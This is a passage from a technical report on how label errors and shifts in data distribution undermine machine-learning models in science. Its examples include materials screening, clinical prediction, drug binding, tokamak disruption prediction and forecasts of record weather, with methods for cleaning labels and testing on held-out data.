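White and colleagues checked the program by hand against about 16,000 structures and reported 95% accuracy. They then ran it on 14 databases with more than 1.9 million structures, and it flagged over 40% of the structures in most of the databases. *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture* describes a separate comparison with the original publications, which found severe errors in about 46% of structures in the widely used CoRE database.

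*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) reports that White's group found 52% of the best candidates from eight recent screening studies to be chemically invalid. Screening selects extreme values, so a material that looks unusually good because of an error is likely to reach the shortlist. Invalid structures can also enter the training data of models that design new materials, and Chung and Lah warn that these models may learn impossible chemistry and generate more of it.

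### Why a good average leaves unforeseen mistakes

Even a developer who knows exactly how often labels are wrong may not know which ones are. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, studied what this means for individual patients. They give "regret" yet another meaning. A prediction has a regret of 1 if it looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right, and a regret of 0 otherwise. In symbols,

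regret = 1 if e_pred ≠ e_true, and 0 if e_pred = e_true

where e_pred is 1 if the model appears to make a mistake, judging by the recorded label, and e_true is 1 if it really makes one. Nagaraj and colleagues prove that the expected regret for a case equals the probability that its label is wrong, given the label and the case's other details. Better training therefore can't remove it. The developer has to correct labels or make fewer predictions.

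Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a genetic disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of the records are wrong, but any patient with a negative result might be one the test missed. They call this a "lottery of mistakes".

Nagaraj and colleagues took five clinical data sets, with between 3,456 and 62,916 patients, and treated the existing labels as true. They changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative, then trained one set of models without correcting for the noise and another with a corrected loss, which they call hedging, using the true noise rates. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the lung-cancer data.

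| Positives changed | Training | True error | Regret | Wrong among predictions that looked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ignore noise | 31.7% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% | Hedge | 30.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | Ignore noise | 33.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| 20% | Hedge | 30.8% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| 40% | Ignore noise | 43.0% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| 40% | Hedge | 31.1% | 19.7% | 11.3% |

Hedging almost cancels the effect of the noise on the average error but doesn't change regret. With two possible answers, regret could hardly change, because checking any prediction against a wrong label gives the wrong verdict. The last column matters more to a doctor. Nagaraj and colleagues describe the 23.4% as a share of all individuals, but their other figures fit only if it is a share of the predictions that looked right, which makes it about 16% of all patients. These patients had cancer, but the model cleared them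 and their records seemed to confirm its prediction. Hedging reduced their number by more than half but couldn't identify the rest.

One method estimates which predictions are most doubtful. It first uses the noise rates and the frequency of the disease to calculate the probability that each recorded label is wrong. It then draws a random set of labels to reverse, keeps the draw only if the number of reversals is plausible, and trains a model on the altered data. After 100 rounds, a case's "ambiguity" is the fraction of rounds in which the model's prediction disagreed with that round's version of the label.

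On one data set about cardiogenic shock, with 40% of the positive labels changed, dropping the most ambiguous 20% of training cases reduced the error on clean test labels by 14.9%. Another test applied a related score to 992 past experiments that searched for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Each experiment was labelled by whether its result was statistically significant. Withholding predictions for the 20% of experiments that this score ranked most doubtful let the model find 10.7% more of the successful ones than using ordinary confidence scores did.

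The clinical noise was artificial, and the method assumes that the developer has described the noise correctly, which is harder with real data. The enhancer study used each experiment's p-value as its false-positive rate, but the significance threshold sets that rate. The study suggests assuming a higher noise rate when in doubt.

### Correcting labels without losing the rare cases

Measuring a sample of cases again is the most direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong. If two independent measurements are each wrong 5% of the time, they disagree in about 9.5% of cases, so the disagreement rate gives an estimate of the error rate. The calculation fails if both measurements share a fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument, or if one is a copy of the other. When a class is rare, a random sample may contain too few cases to estimate its error rate well. Two hundred cases drawn from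 a set with 1% positives will contain about two of them, so it is better to recheck every recorded positive and a random sample of the negatives.

*MOFChecker* is another program that looks for faulty crystal structures. Its developers checked samples of its results by hand and found that 2.5% of 200 structures that passed were wrong, and 8% of 300 that failed were right. Some of the wrongly rejected structures contained metals with variable oxidation states or unusual carbon ions, so deleting every failure would remove valid but uncommon chemistry. Dropping measurements that disagree carries a similar risk. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* excluded 49 pairs of measurements that differed by more than a factor of ten. This rule is a sensible way to remove noise, but it would also remove a compound that really behaves differently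 under different conditions.

Developers can use confident learning, the method behind the 2021 benchmark audit, to look for wrong labels without new measurements. They split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model is tested on labels it was trained on. For each class, they average the predicted probability of that class over the cases labelled with it. A spectrum labelled "dangerous" becomes suspect if its predicted probability of being harmless reaches the average for spectra labelled "harmless". Developers then count the suspects for each pair of classes to estimate the noise matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label.

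This assumes that errors depend only on the class and that the model is mostly right. Suppose the library has only 12 spectra of a shielded source, all correctly labelled, and they look much like spectra of ceramic tiles. A model trained on thousands of tile spectra may classify all 12 as harmless with high confidence, and an automatic cleaning program would then delete the only examples of that source. In the 2021 audit, people confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as errors, so the flags are best used to decide what to recheck. Learned models can also correctly accept unusual cases that rules reject. Chung and Lah describe one that classified Cu-BTC, a well-known MOF, as valid after rule-based programs had rejected it for its unusual metal sites.

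Loss correction keeps every case and uses the noise matrix to adjust the training loss. For symmetric noise with two classes, the corrected loss is

L_corrected = [ (1 − r) × L(recorded label) − r × L(other label) ] / (1 − 2r)

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the possible label errors. Nagaraj's hedged models used a version for class-dependent noise. The developer has to know the noise matrix, and the division by 1 − 2r magnifies random variation as r approaches one half. Rare cases are also at risk, even though nobody deletes them, because the corrected training in effect gives each case its most likely true label. If two-thirds of the recorded positives of a certain kind are false, a model that can't tell the true ones from the false ones learns to classify the whole group as negative. This is the best answer if all errors count equally, but it can be a terrible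 one when a miss does a thousand times more harm than a false alarm.

With reweighting, some cases count for less in training. Chen and colleagues' method chooses the weights and the model together, by minimising

p₁L₁ + … + p_N L_N + γ × D(p)

where L₁ to L_N are the losses on the N training cases, p₁ to p_N are their weights, and D(p) measures how far the weights have moved from being equal. Moving weight from a difficult case to the easiest one reduces the loss but incurs a penalty of γ. The weight of a case therefore falls to zero if its loss exceeds the smallest loss by more than γ.

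Chen and colleagues tested this on 48,000 images of handwritten digits, 9,600 of them with randomly chosen wrong labels, and distorted the images during training. The method almost entirely removed 9,286 of the wrong labels, along with 1,151 of the 38,400 right ones. Removing 3% of the correctly labeled images may be harmless with digits, but a rare source can make up far less than 3% of a library, and its spectra tend to have high losses because the model has seen so few of them. Random mistakes are also easier to spot than a technician's consistent confusion of two similar isotopes.

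Reweighting for noise assumes that a case with a high loss probably has a wrong label. Training for the worst case assumes the opposite and gives difficult cases more weight. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) calls these the optimistic and pessimistic principles, and suggests the first for contamination that can be corrected and the second for changes after deployment. A developer can't tell from a high loss alone which principle applies.

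Settling a disputed label may require expert adjudication, in which several specialists judge the case independently and then discuss it or pass it to a senior colleague. This assumes that the evidence can settle the question and that the experts don't all make the same mistake. Voting works well for familiar cases. If three experts are each right 90% of the time, independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if each recognises a rare condition only 30% of the time, the majority recognises it only 22% of the time, less often than one expert alone. When a single expert thinks something is dangerous, it therefore deserves another measurement before the majority overrules them.

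Sometimes even experts cannot determine the correct label. Chung and Lah discuss a nickel framework whose database entry misplaces hydrogen atoms because of a curator's mistake. They checked the original paper and found two plausible structures, but neither the paper nor the deposited file showed which was correct. The curators of the CoRE database now separate doubtful entries from the rest. Their 2025 report lists 17,202 structures as ready for simulation and 23,635 as not ready, and leaves the ambiguous ones unresolved. The crossing's library could likewise keep a disputed spectrum out of routine training but store it with every expert's opinion, for testers to use when they look for sources the model might miss.

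## Testing a model on data unlike its training data

Even with perfect labels, a library describes only traffic the agency has seen. A test on part of that library shows how well the model would do if new traffic were like the old. To learn how well it will do next winter or at another crossing, the testers have to work out what will change and build that change into the test.

### Which part of the data changes

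Let x stand for an input, such as a spectrum, and y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

A covariate shift changes only the input distribution, P(x). This happens when chemists begin to study a new family of alloys. The new crystals differ from those in the training data, but the relationship between a crystal and its energy stays the same.

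A label shift, also called a prior shift, changes only the factor P(y). This can happen in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot gas of charged particles. Sometimes the plasma suddenly collapses, which physicists call a disruption. If operators learn to avoid most disruptions but the remaining ones begin with the same warning signs, only the frequency of disruptions has changed.

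In a concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. A plasma density that is routine in one tokamak may come just before a disruption in another, and correcting for how often disruptions occur in each won't fix the prediction.

New inputs alone can reveal a change in P(x). If the inputs look the same and only the answers differ, detecting the change requires measuring new answers. Real changes are often mixtures, and a new tokamak can differ from the old ones in all three ways.

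### How the mix of cases changes the average

Suppose the border model is wrong on 1% of ordinary loads and 20% of heavily shielded ones. If a share w of the traffic is heavily shielded,

overall error = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 20%

The model's error rate is 1% on unshielded loads and 20% on shielded ones. When 5% of loads are shielded, the overall error is 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%. If half are shielded, the overall error rises to 0.5% + 10% = 10.5%, more than five times as high, even though the model and its error rate on each kind of load are unchanged.

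Which model looks best can also depend on the mix. Another model that is wrong on 2.5% of both kinds of load would do worse on the old traffic, but better once shielded loads make up more than about 8% of the traffic.

A random sample of the old traffic gives little information about shielded loads, the group that matters here. A sample of 1,000 loads would include about 50 shielded ones. If the model got 10 of those wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on shielded loads would run from about 10% to 34%. The testers therefore need to collect more shielded loads than random sampling provides.

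### Deciding what to hold out

Splitting the library at random hides all of these changes, because the training and test sets then have the same mix of cases. Testers should start by writing down how the cases the model will be used on will differ from those in the library. At the crossing, the list might include winter cargo, lorries from the new motorway and a second crossing in the mountains.

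For each item on the list, the testers keep a whole block of data out of training, such as all of last winter or everything recorded at one site. Laboratories can hold out a machine or a family of materials, and forecasters can hold out the most extreme weather. If the same lorry crosses every Tuesday and its spectra are in both the training and test data, the model can do well on those test spectra just by recognising the lorry.

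The testers should report the error for each group of test cases beside the average, along with the number of cases in each group, because a small group can have a high error by chance. If a model's true error is 10% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the worst group will typically have a measured error of about 18%.

The model's score should also be compared with those of simple methods that take little effort to try, such as always giving the most common answer, copying the answer of the most similar known case, or fitting a simple formula. A complicated model that can't beat these on the held-out block has learned little that applies to new conditions.

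In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) split the data by date. They used the Materials Project, a public database of calculated material properties. They took models trained on the 69,239 materials in the 2018 version and applied them to 5,539 metal alloys that appeared only in the 2021 version. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, which helps to show whether the compound is stable. The table gives average errors in electronvolts (eV) per atom. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average value.

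| Model | Error, random test on 2018 data | Error, new alloys | R², new alloys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN (graph neural network) | 0.022 | 0.297 | 0.194 |
| Boosted trees | 0.075 | 0.239 | 0.582 |
| Linear model plus random forest | 0.108 | 0.327 | 0.469 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.382 | −0.119 |

ALIGNN, the most accurate model on the random test, made errors more than 13 times as large on the new alloys, where the much simpler boosted trees were more accurate. The random forest did worse than guessing the average. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the 2018 test covered all kinds of material and the later one covered only alloys. But ALIGNN's error was between 0.5 and 3.5 eV per atom for many of the high-energy alloys, and it predicted negative formation energies for some of them, which would have misled a chemist into expecting them to form readily.

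Counting the training examples of each type would not have predicted these failures. The 2018 data held only 15 alloys with one crystal symmetry, yet ALIGNN did well on 538 new alloys with the same symmetry. Most of its bad predictions were for strongly distorted crystals whose atoms had few neighbours. On a map that places materials with similar features close together, these crystals formed a separate cluster away from the training alloys.

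The models also disagreed about them. Li and colleagues used the disagreements to sort the new alloys into two groups. The predictions of ALIGNN and the boosted trees differed by an average of 0.69 eV per atom in one group and 0.07 in the other. Developers could have seen both the island and the disagreement before anyone calculated the true energies.

### When an unfamiliar case is not a hard one

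Despite the alloy results, models often predict well for kinds of material they were not trained on. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, found this in most of more than 700 tests on three databases. Each test removed one group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, then had the model predict that group's formation energies. In the tests that left out a single element from the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of cases, and boosted trees did in 68%.

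A material can contain an element missing from the training data and still resemble many materials in it. When researchers left all magnesium compounds in one database out of the training data, 76% of these compounds still lay in regions that the remaining data covered well, so predicting them was interpolation between known cases. When they left out oxygen compounds instead, about 87% lay outside such regions, and the model's R² on these was close to zero.

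The 2024 study applied the same check to a well-known claim that large models trained on simpler materials had unexpectedly learned to handle materials with five or more elements. It found that 92% of those materials were inside the region the training data covered.

More training data improved interpolation but could make predictions worse on the hard cases. When the training set without hydrogen compounds grew from about 10,000 materials to about a million, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, because the model increasingly fit patterns that hydrogen does not follow. Testing only on the easy cases would have missed this increase in error.

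The line between inside and outside the training data is approximate. The researchers drew it with a density threshold on a two-dimensional map, and predictions for some materials in well-covered regions still had large errors. An interpolation test gives the right estimate for a laboratory that will only interpolate, but it misleads when someone uses it to support a claim about materials of a truly different kind. A tester should therefore report both how far the held-out cases lie from the training data and what makes them new.

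### Near-duplicates in drug-binding data

A test can also be too easy when the training data contains close copies of its cases. Drug designers use models to predict binding affinity, how tightly a small molecule attaches to a protein. Many developers train these models on PDBbind, a database of proteins with molecules attached, and test them on a separate benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every test case with every training case on the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the molecule and the molecule's position in the protein. They found close matches in the training data for 49% of the test cases.

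To show how much this helps, they wrote a program that predicts affinity by averaging the affinities of the five most similar training cases. It has no model of binding, yet its score was competitive with some published neural networks. They also deleted all information about the protein from the inputs of their own network, GEMS. It still beat several published models, even though affinity depends on both the protein and the molecule that binds to it.

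Graber and colleagues then created CleanSplit by removing 4% of the training cases for resembling test cases and another 7.8% for resembling each other. Affinities are on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference. Pafnucy, an established model, had a typical error of 1.05 units after training on the original data and 1.48 after training on CleanSplit. A typical prediction therefore went from being wrong by a factor of 11 to being wrong by a factor of 30. The performance of GenScore, a newer model, fell much less. The team could retrain only these two leading models, because others lacked public code, instructions or data.

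The filter's design may explain some of the drop. It removed similar cases only if their affinities were within a factor of ten of the test case's. Those outside that range were kept as useful examples of small changes with large effects, but they can also mislead a model that relies on similarity.

The best evidence comes from 144 test cases that never had close matches in the training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.48 when trained on all the data and 1.37 when trained on CleanSplit, which is about 12% smaller. The smaller set probably helped because training on near-duplicates encourages memorising. This improvement did not show on the original benchmark, where the version trained on all the data scored better.

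Researchers can also separate training and test data by date. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cleaned split and added a test set of structures deposited since 2020. *GRIPHIN*, a later affinity model, reports results on both cleaned splits. Splitting by date is only a partial safeguard, because chemists often publish new molecules that closely resemble old ones.

### Predicting disruptions in a tokamak that has not run yet

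The hardest version of this test uses data from a machine that was left out of training entirely, such as a tokamak. During a disruption, a tokamak's plasma loses its heat and current within milliseconds, which can melt surfaces and put enormous forces on the structure. A model that detects the warning signs can trigger a protective shutdown or steer the plasma away from danger.

Existing tokamaks can survive many disruptions, so researchers have plenty of examples. ITER, the very large tokamak that an international partnership is building in France, cannot supply as many. According to Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, its disruption rate must stay below 1% at full power. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques* gives a rate of about 20% for one of the main operating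 modes at JET, a European tokamak.

Even checking a model on ITER would be slow. MIT's *Developing and Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Disruption Prediction* states that commercial tokamaks need a model that catches more than 95% of disruptions. By the same reasoning as for the border detector, showing with 95% confidence that a model meets this requirement takes 59 disruptions without a miss. If 1% of runs ended in disruption, collecting that many would take about 5,900 runs, and the machine would need protection from the first run.

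*Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (2020) tested how well a model transfers between three existing tokamaks. Each score is the chance that the model rates a random disruptive run as more dangerous than a random safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test machine | Trained on that machine | Trained on the other two | Same, plus 20 runs from the test machine |
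|---|---|---|---|
| EAST (China) | 0.973 | 0.806 | 0.837 |
| DIII-D (US) | 0.947 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| Alcator C-Mod (US) | 0.799 | 0.588 | 0.631 |

The 20 extra runs, half of them disruptive, recovered only part of the loss. In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers trained a model on 20 disruptive runs and all 5,995 safe training runs from EAST, plus the disruptive runs from the two American machines. It scored 0.959 on EAST. Adding safe runs from the American machines made the results worse. Plasmas seem to approach a disruption in similar ways on every machine but to behave differently on each in normal operation. This is useful for ITER because it can collect safe runs, though even 20 disruptions may be too many.

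Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid using any real disruptions from the new machine. They trained a model on data from EAST and tested it on 1,596 runs from J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak; 296 of the runs ended in disruption. They also simulated J-TEXT plasmas and calculated what the machine's instruments would have recorded. The simulated signals were too clean, so they gave these signals the frequency pattern of real EAST signals without changing their timing.

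| Training | Disruptions caught | Safe runs with a false alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST runs only | 99% | 91% | 26% |
| With pre-training on unlabelled EAST data | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With pre-training and raw simulated signals | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With pre-training and adjusted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% |

On EAST, the model had caught 91% of disruptions with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Its best accuracy on J-TEXT was 57%, well below the 81% that a model would get by never raising an alarm, though such a model would miss every disruption.

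Most of the rise from 50% to 57%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the simulations, comes from the model raising fewer alarms, both correct and false. Compared with pre-training alone, it gave about 143 fewer false alarms and missed about 30 more disruptions. That exchange is worthwhile only if a missed disruption does less harm than about five false alarms, and on ITER it would probably do far more. As the paper describes it, one step also matched simulated signals to real ones from J-TEXT, and a machine that has never run could not provide real signals.

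The choice of model doesn't solve the problem either. DisruptionBench, a benchmark by Spangher, Bonotto and colleagues (2025), has nine tasks on the same three machines as the 2020 study. The tasks differ in whether the training data includes no data, a little or a lot from the target machine. One of the four types of model they tested was consistently strong and had the best overall score when training and test data came from the same machine, but two others could beat it when there was little training data from the target machine.

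In the June 2026 lecture *AI-accelerated fusion*, Cristina Rea of MIT still listed shifts in data among the main challenges for trustworthy machine learning in fusion. She also described a success on TCV, a Swiss tokamak, where a model designed a safe way to shut down a plasma that was only slightly outside its training data. The model combined basic equations for energy and particles with neural networks and learned from about 400 runs. TCV has carbon walls, so the experiment did not address tungsten, which Rea calls a major challenge for such shutdowns on high-performance machines.

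### Training for the expected change

If the developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can give more weight to the cases that will become common. This is importance weighting. In a covariate shift, the weight of a case is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and the average of w(x) × loss over the old data estimates the average loss on the new data. If shielded loads go from 5% to 50% of the traffic, each one gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and each ordinary load gets 0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53. Applied to the old test set, these weights turn the error of 1.95% into the correct 10.5%. Developers can also use them in training, so that the model works harder on shielded loads.

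When the groups are unlabelled, a second model can learn to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the old and new samples are the same size and this model estimates a probability s that a case is new, the case's weight is about s / (1 − s).

Large weights make the result depend heavily on a few cases. With the weights above, an average over 1,000 loads is about as precise as one over 190 equally weighted loads. Like the minimax regret guarantee, the method fails if the old data contain no ceramic tiles. It also doesn't correct for a concept shift, because it works only if the old answers are still right.

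Developers who don't know the future mix can train for the worst group:

minimise over h the largest of R₁(h), …, R_K(h)

where R₁ to R_K are the model's average losses in K groups. The training program repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Any mixture's error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it can never exceed the worst group's. If the model is wrong on at most 2.5% of every group, it is wrong on at most 2.5% of any mix of them.

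Worst-group training is a simple case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over a set of possible distributions. As described earlier, a group with unavoidable errors can dominate the training. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, and only if their error rates hold on new cases. A very flexible network can fit the training cases in every group almost perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve, and still fail on new shielded loads. Developers may have to limit such a network's flexibility or stop its training early.

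If developers have a few labelled cases from the new setting, they can fine-tune an existing model by continuing to train it on those cases. *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022) moved a model from J-TEXT to EAST with only 20 EAST runs. On a new machine's first run, there are no cases to fine-tune on, so *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) proposes keeping the old machine's model and changing only its alarm threshold.

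The choice of new cases can matter more than their number. In the 2022 alloy study, Li and colleagues added 50 of the 5,539 new alloys to the random forest's training data and retrained it. Its error was 0.27 eV per atom when the 50 were picked at random and 0.13 when they came from the cluster of unfamiliar crystals. Random picking needed five times as many alloys to match the lower error. Choosing the alloys on which three models disagreed most worked slightly better still. New cases used for training can't also serve as test cases, so a laboratory that can obtain only 20 has to divide them between the two uses.

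### Whether special training methods beat ordinary training

Developers often have no data from the new setting. Domain generalisation methods therefore train a model on several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and look for patterns that hold in all of them. Many papers have reported that these methods work better than ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that earlier comparisons of methods designed for unseen data sources were unreliable because they used different data sets, networks and tuning. They built a common test with seven collections of images and found that carefully implemented ordinary training, which simply minimises the average loss, matched or beat the specially designed methods across all of them. They also pointed out that every method has settings to choose, and that a source is no longer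 unseen if researchers use results from it to choose them. They therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

Their result does not mean that ordinary training works well in new settings, since all the methods can fail there. It also does not settle whether adaptation helps when developers have at least some data from the target setting. For example, learning from unlabelled spectra improved the network that identified radioactive sources. On J-TEXT, where real data were assumed to be unavailable, elaborate alignment mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

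Later scientific tests give some support to their scepticism, though they mostly compare types of model rather than training methods. Boosted trees beat a leading neural network on the new alloys, and a random forest came first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest left-out elements. A developer who proposes a special method for a high-regret decision should show that it beats well-tuned ordinary training on the same held-out block, with settings chosen before anyone looks at that block.

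### What pre-training adds

Developers can also prepare for unfamiliar cases by taking a large pre-trained model, which has learned general patterns from a huge collection of data, usually without labels, and adapting it to their task. The evidence that this reduces the loss on unfamiliar cases is mixed.

In the drug-binding study, Graber and colleagues gave GEMS features from language models trained on protein sequences and chemical formulas. These features improved the benchmark score when GEMS was trained on CleanSplit, but not when it was trained on the original data. Near-duplicates had apparently made the features unnecessary, so developers relying on the leaky test would have discarded something useful.

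Pre-training also helped on J-TEXT. Without it, the model raised an alarm on nearly every run, including safe ones. Pre-training on 18 million unlabelled segments of EAST data widened the gap between the share of disruptions the model caught and its false-alarm rate from 8 to 23 percentage points, but the model is still far from usable.

In the materials tests, a model built on a large language model, which took text descriptions of crystals as input, predicted formation energies well on a random split but was the worst of the five models for most elements left out of training. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated each element's symbol as an ordinary word, whereas the other models were given properties such as the element's electronegativity and place in the periodic table. A random forest given suitable properties can therefore extrapolate better than a much larger model without them.

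Pre-training makes it harder to tell which test cases are new to a model. A protein language model was probably pre-trained on the sequences of many test proteins, although not on their binding affinities. Testers therefore have to compare the held-out cases with the pre-training data as well. If the model's developer won't disclose those data, the safest test uses measurements made after the model was finished.

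## A worked test: forecasting record-breaking weather

Weather services collect new measurements every few hours, so they can always test a forecasting model on data from after its training. They also have physics-based models, which are a strong alternative to machine learning. In 2026, researchers used both to test whether machine-learning models fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data. They published apparently opposite answers within about six months.

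### Two ways to make a forecast

Both kinds of forecast start from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid around the Earth. A weather centre produces the analysis by combining the latest observations with an earlier short-range forecast.

A physics-based model then uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each grid cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other features too small for the grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading model of this type. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single run. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points,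 and their spread shows which outcomes are plausible.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Developers usually train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's past weather. A typical network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and training reduces the average error over decades of these six-hour predictions. A five-day forecast requires 20 steps. The first step starts from the analysis, and each later step starts from the network's previous output. The whole forecast takes only minutes on a single chip.

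A record is a hard test for such a network because the network has to predict a value that no training example for that place and time of year contained. The physical equations apply equally whether or not a record is broken. Records are also so rare that they barely affect an average score.

### Storms missing from the training data

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by deleting the extremes from the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, which some of the same researchers had published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They trained a version of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-step scale, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong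 storms from only one ocean basin, the Atlantic or the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned about them from the other basin.

The 2026 paper looks for the same effect in a real case. In April 2024, a storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to a 100 km-wide square around Dubai. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Two learned models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm at that range, but 44 mm one day ahead.

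The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms "translocation" and learning from weaker storms in the same place "extrapolation". To find out which explained the forecast, they capped rainfall in the training data at 30 mm in 12 hours for all similar storms outside the Dubai area, left Dubai's data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the result. The altered model still predicted the storm's winds and pressure well, but its rainfall forecast dropped to slightly above 30 mm.

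This is good evidence that rain in other regions affected the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the cap not only removed the heavy storms but also taught the model, falsely, that even the most powerful storms of this type bring at most 30 mm. Deleting those storms and training GraphCast from scratch would have been a cleaner test, but would have taken a great deal of computing. The result resembles the one for magnesium compounds, which were absent from a model's training data but similar to materials in it. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm accurately, so the case doesn't show that learned models are better.

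### A year of broken records

A model can forecast a single storm well by luck. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore collected every record set on land outside Antarctica in 2020. For each of 244,450 grid cells and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted a record when a 2020 value at midnight or noon Greenwich time went beyond these extremes. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so the number of separate weather events is far smaller.

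The test compared HRES with three families of learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But on the records alone, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Repeating the test on 2018 data gave the same pattern.

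The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, whereas HRES's errors grew much less or hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the learned models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. If they are right, a heat-warning service that chose its model by average error would have chosen the one that does worse on the most dangerous days.

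### Why even a perfect forecast falls short

Even perfect learned models would show some of this shortfall. Suppose the temperature differs from normal by S + U. A forecaster can calculate S from today's weather, but U depends on details nobody can observe. S and U are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

S has the smallest average squared error of any forecast. It is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes given what is known today. Each learned model in the 2020 test issues a single forecast. GraphCast's training reduced squared error, which pushes its forecasts towards the conditional mean. The training of Pangu-Weather and FuXi reduced absolute error, which pushes their forecasts towards the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. In this example the median is also S.

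Among the days when the temperature turned out to be +3, S and U each contributed 1.5 on average because they vary equally, so the perfect forecasts for those days averaged +1.5. Among the days when it was +4, the forecasts averaged +2. The shortfall grows from 1.5 to 2 even though the forecasts have no ceiling. They are also unbiased, because the temperature averages +1.5 across all the days with a forecast of +1.5.

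Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Beyond the record*. If researchers keep only the outcomes above some threshold, a perfect mean forecast will be too low on average, and raising the threshold can't reduce the shortfall. Errors that grow with the margin of the record therefore don't by themselves show that a model has a ceiling. The proof holds for a fixed state of knowledge, whereas real tests combine many places and dates, so their error curves can be less regular.

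Judging forecasts only on extreme days can favour a worse forecaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. On the +3 days, a rival who doubles every perfect forecast would predict exactly +3 on average, with a mean squared error of 2, compared with 2.75 for the perfect forecasts. Over all days, the rival's error is 2 and the perfect forecaster's is 1, because the rival often predicts heat that doesn't occur.

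It also affects another result from the Dubai study. Sun and colleagues picked the five wettest storms of a similar type from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Choosing the storms for their high rainfall made part of that gap inevitable. Sun and colleagues attribute some of the gap to neural networks' tendency to blur small-scale detail.

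To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, even though developers had adapted this version of GraphCast to run on ECMWF's current analyses and fine-tuned it on data that included 2020. However, this comparison used far fewer cases.

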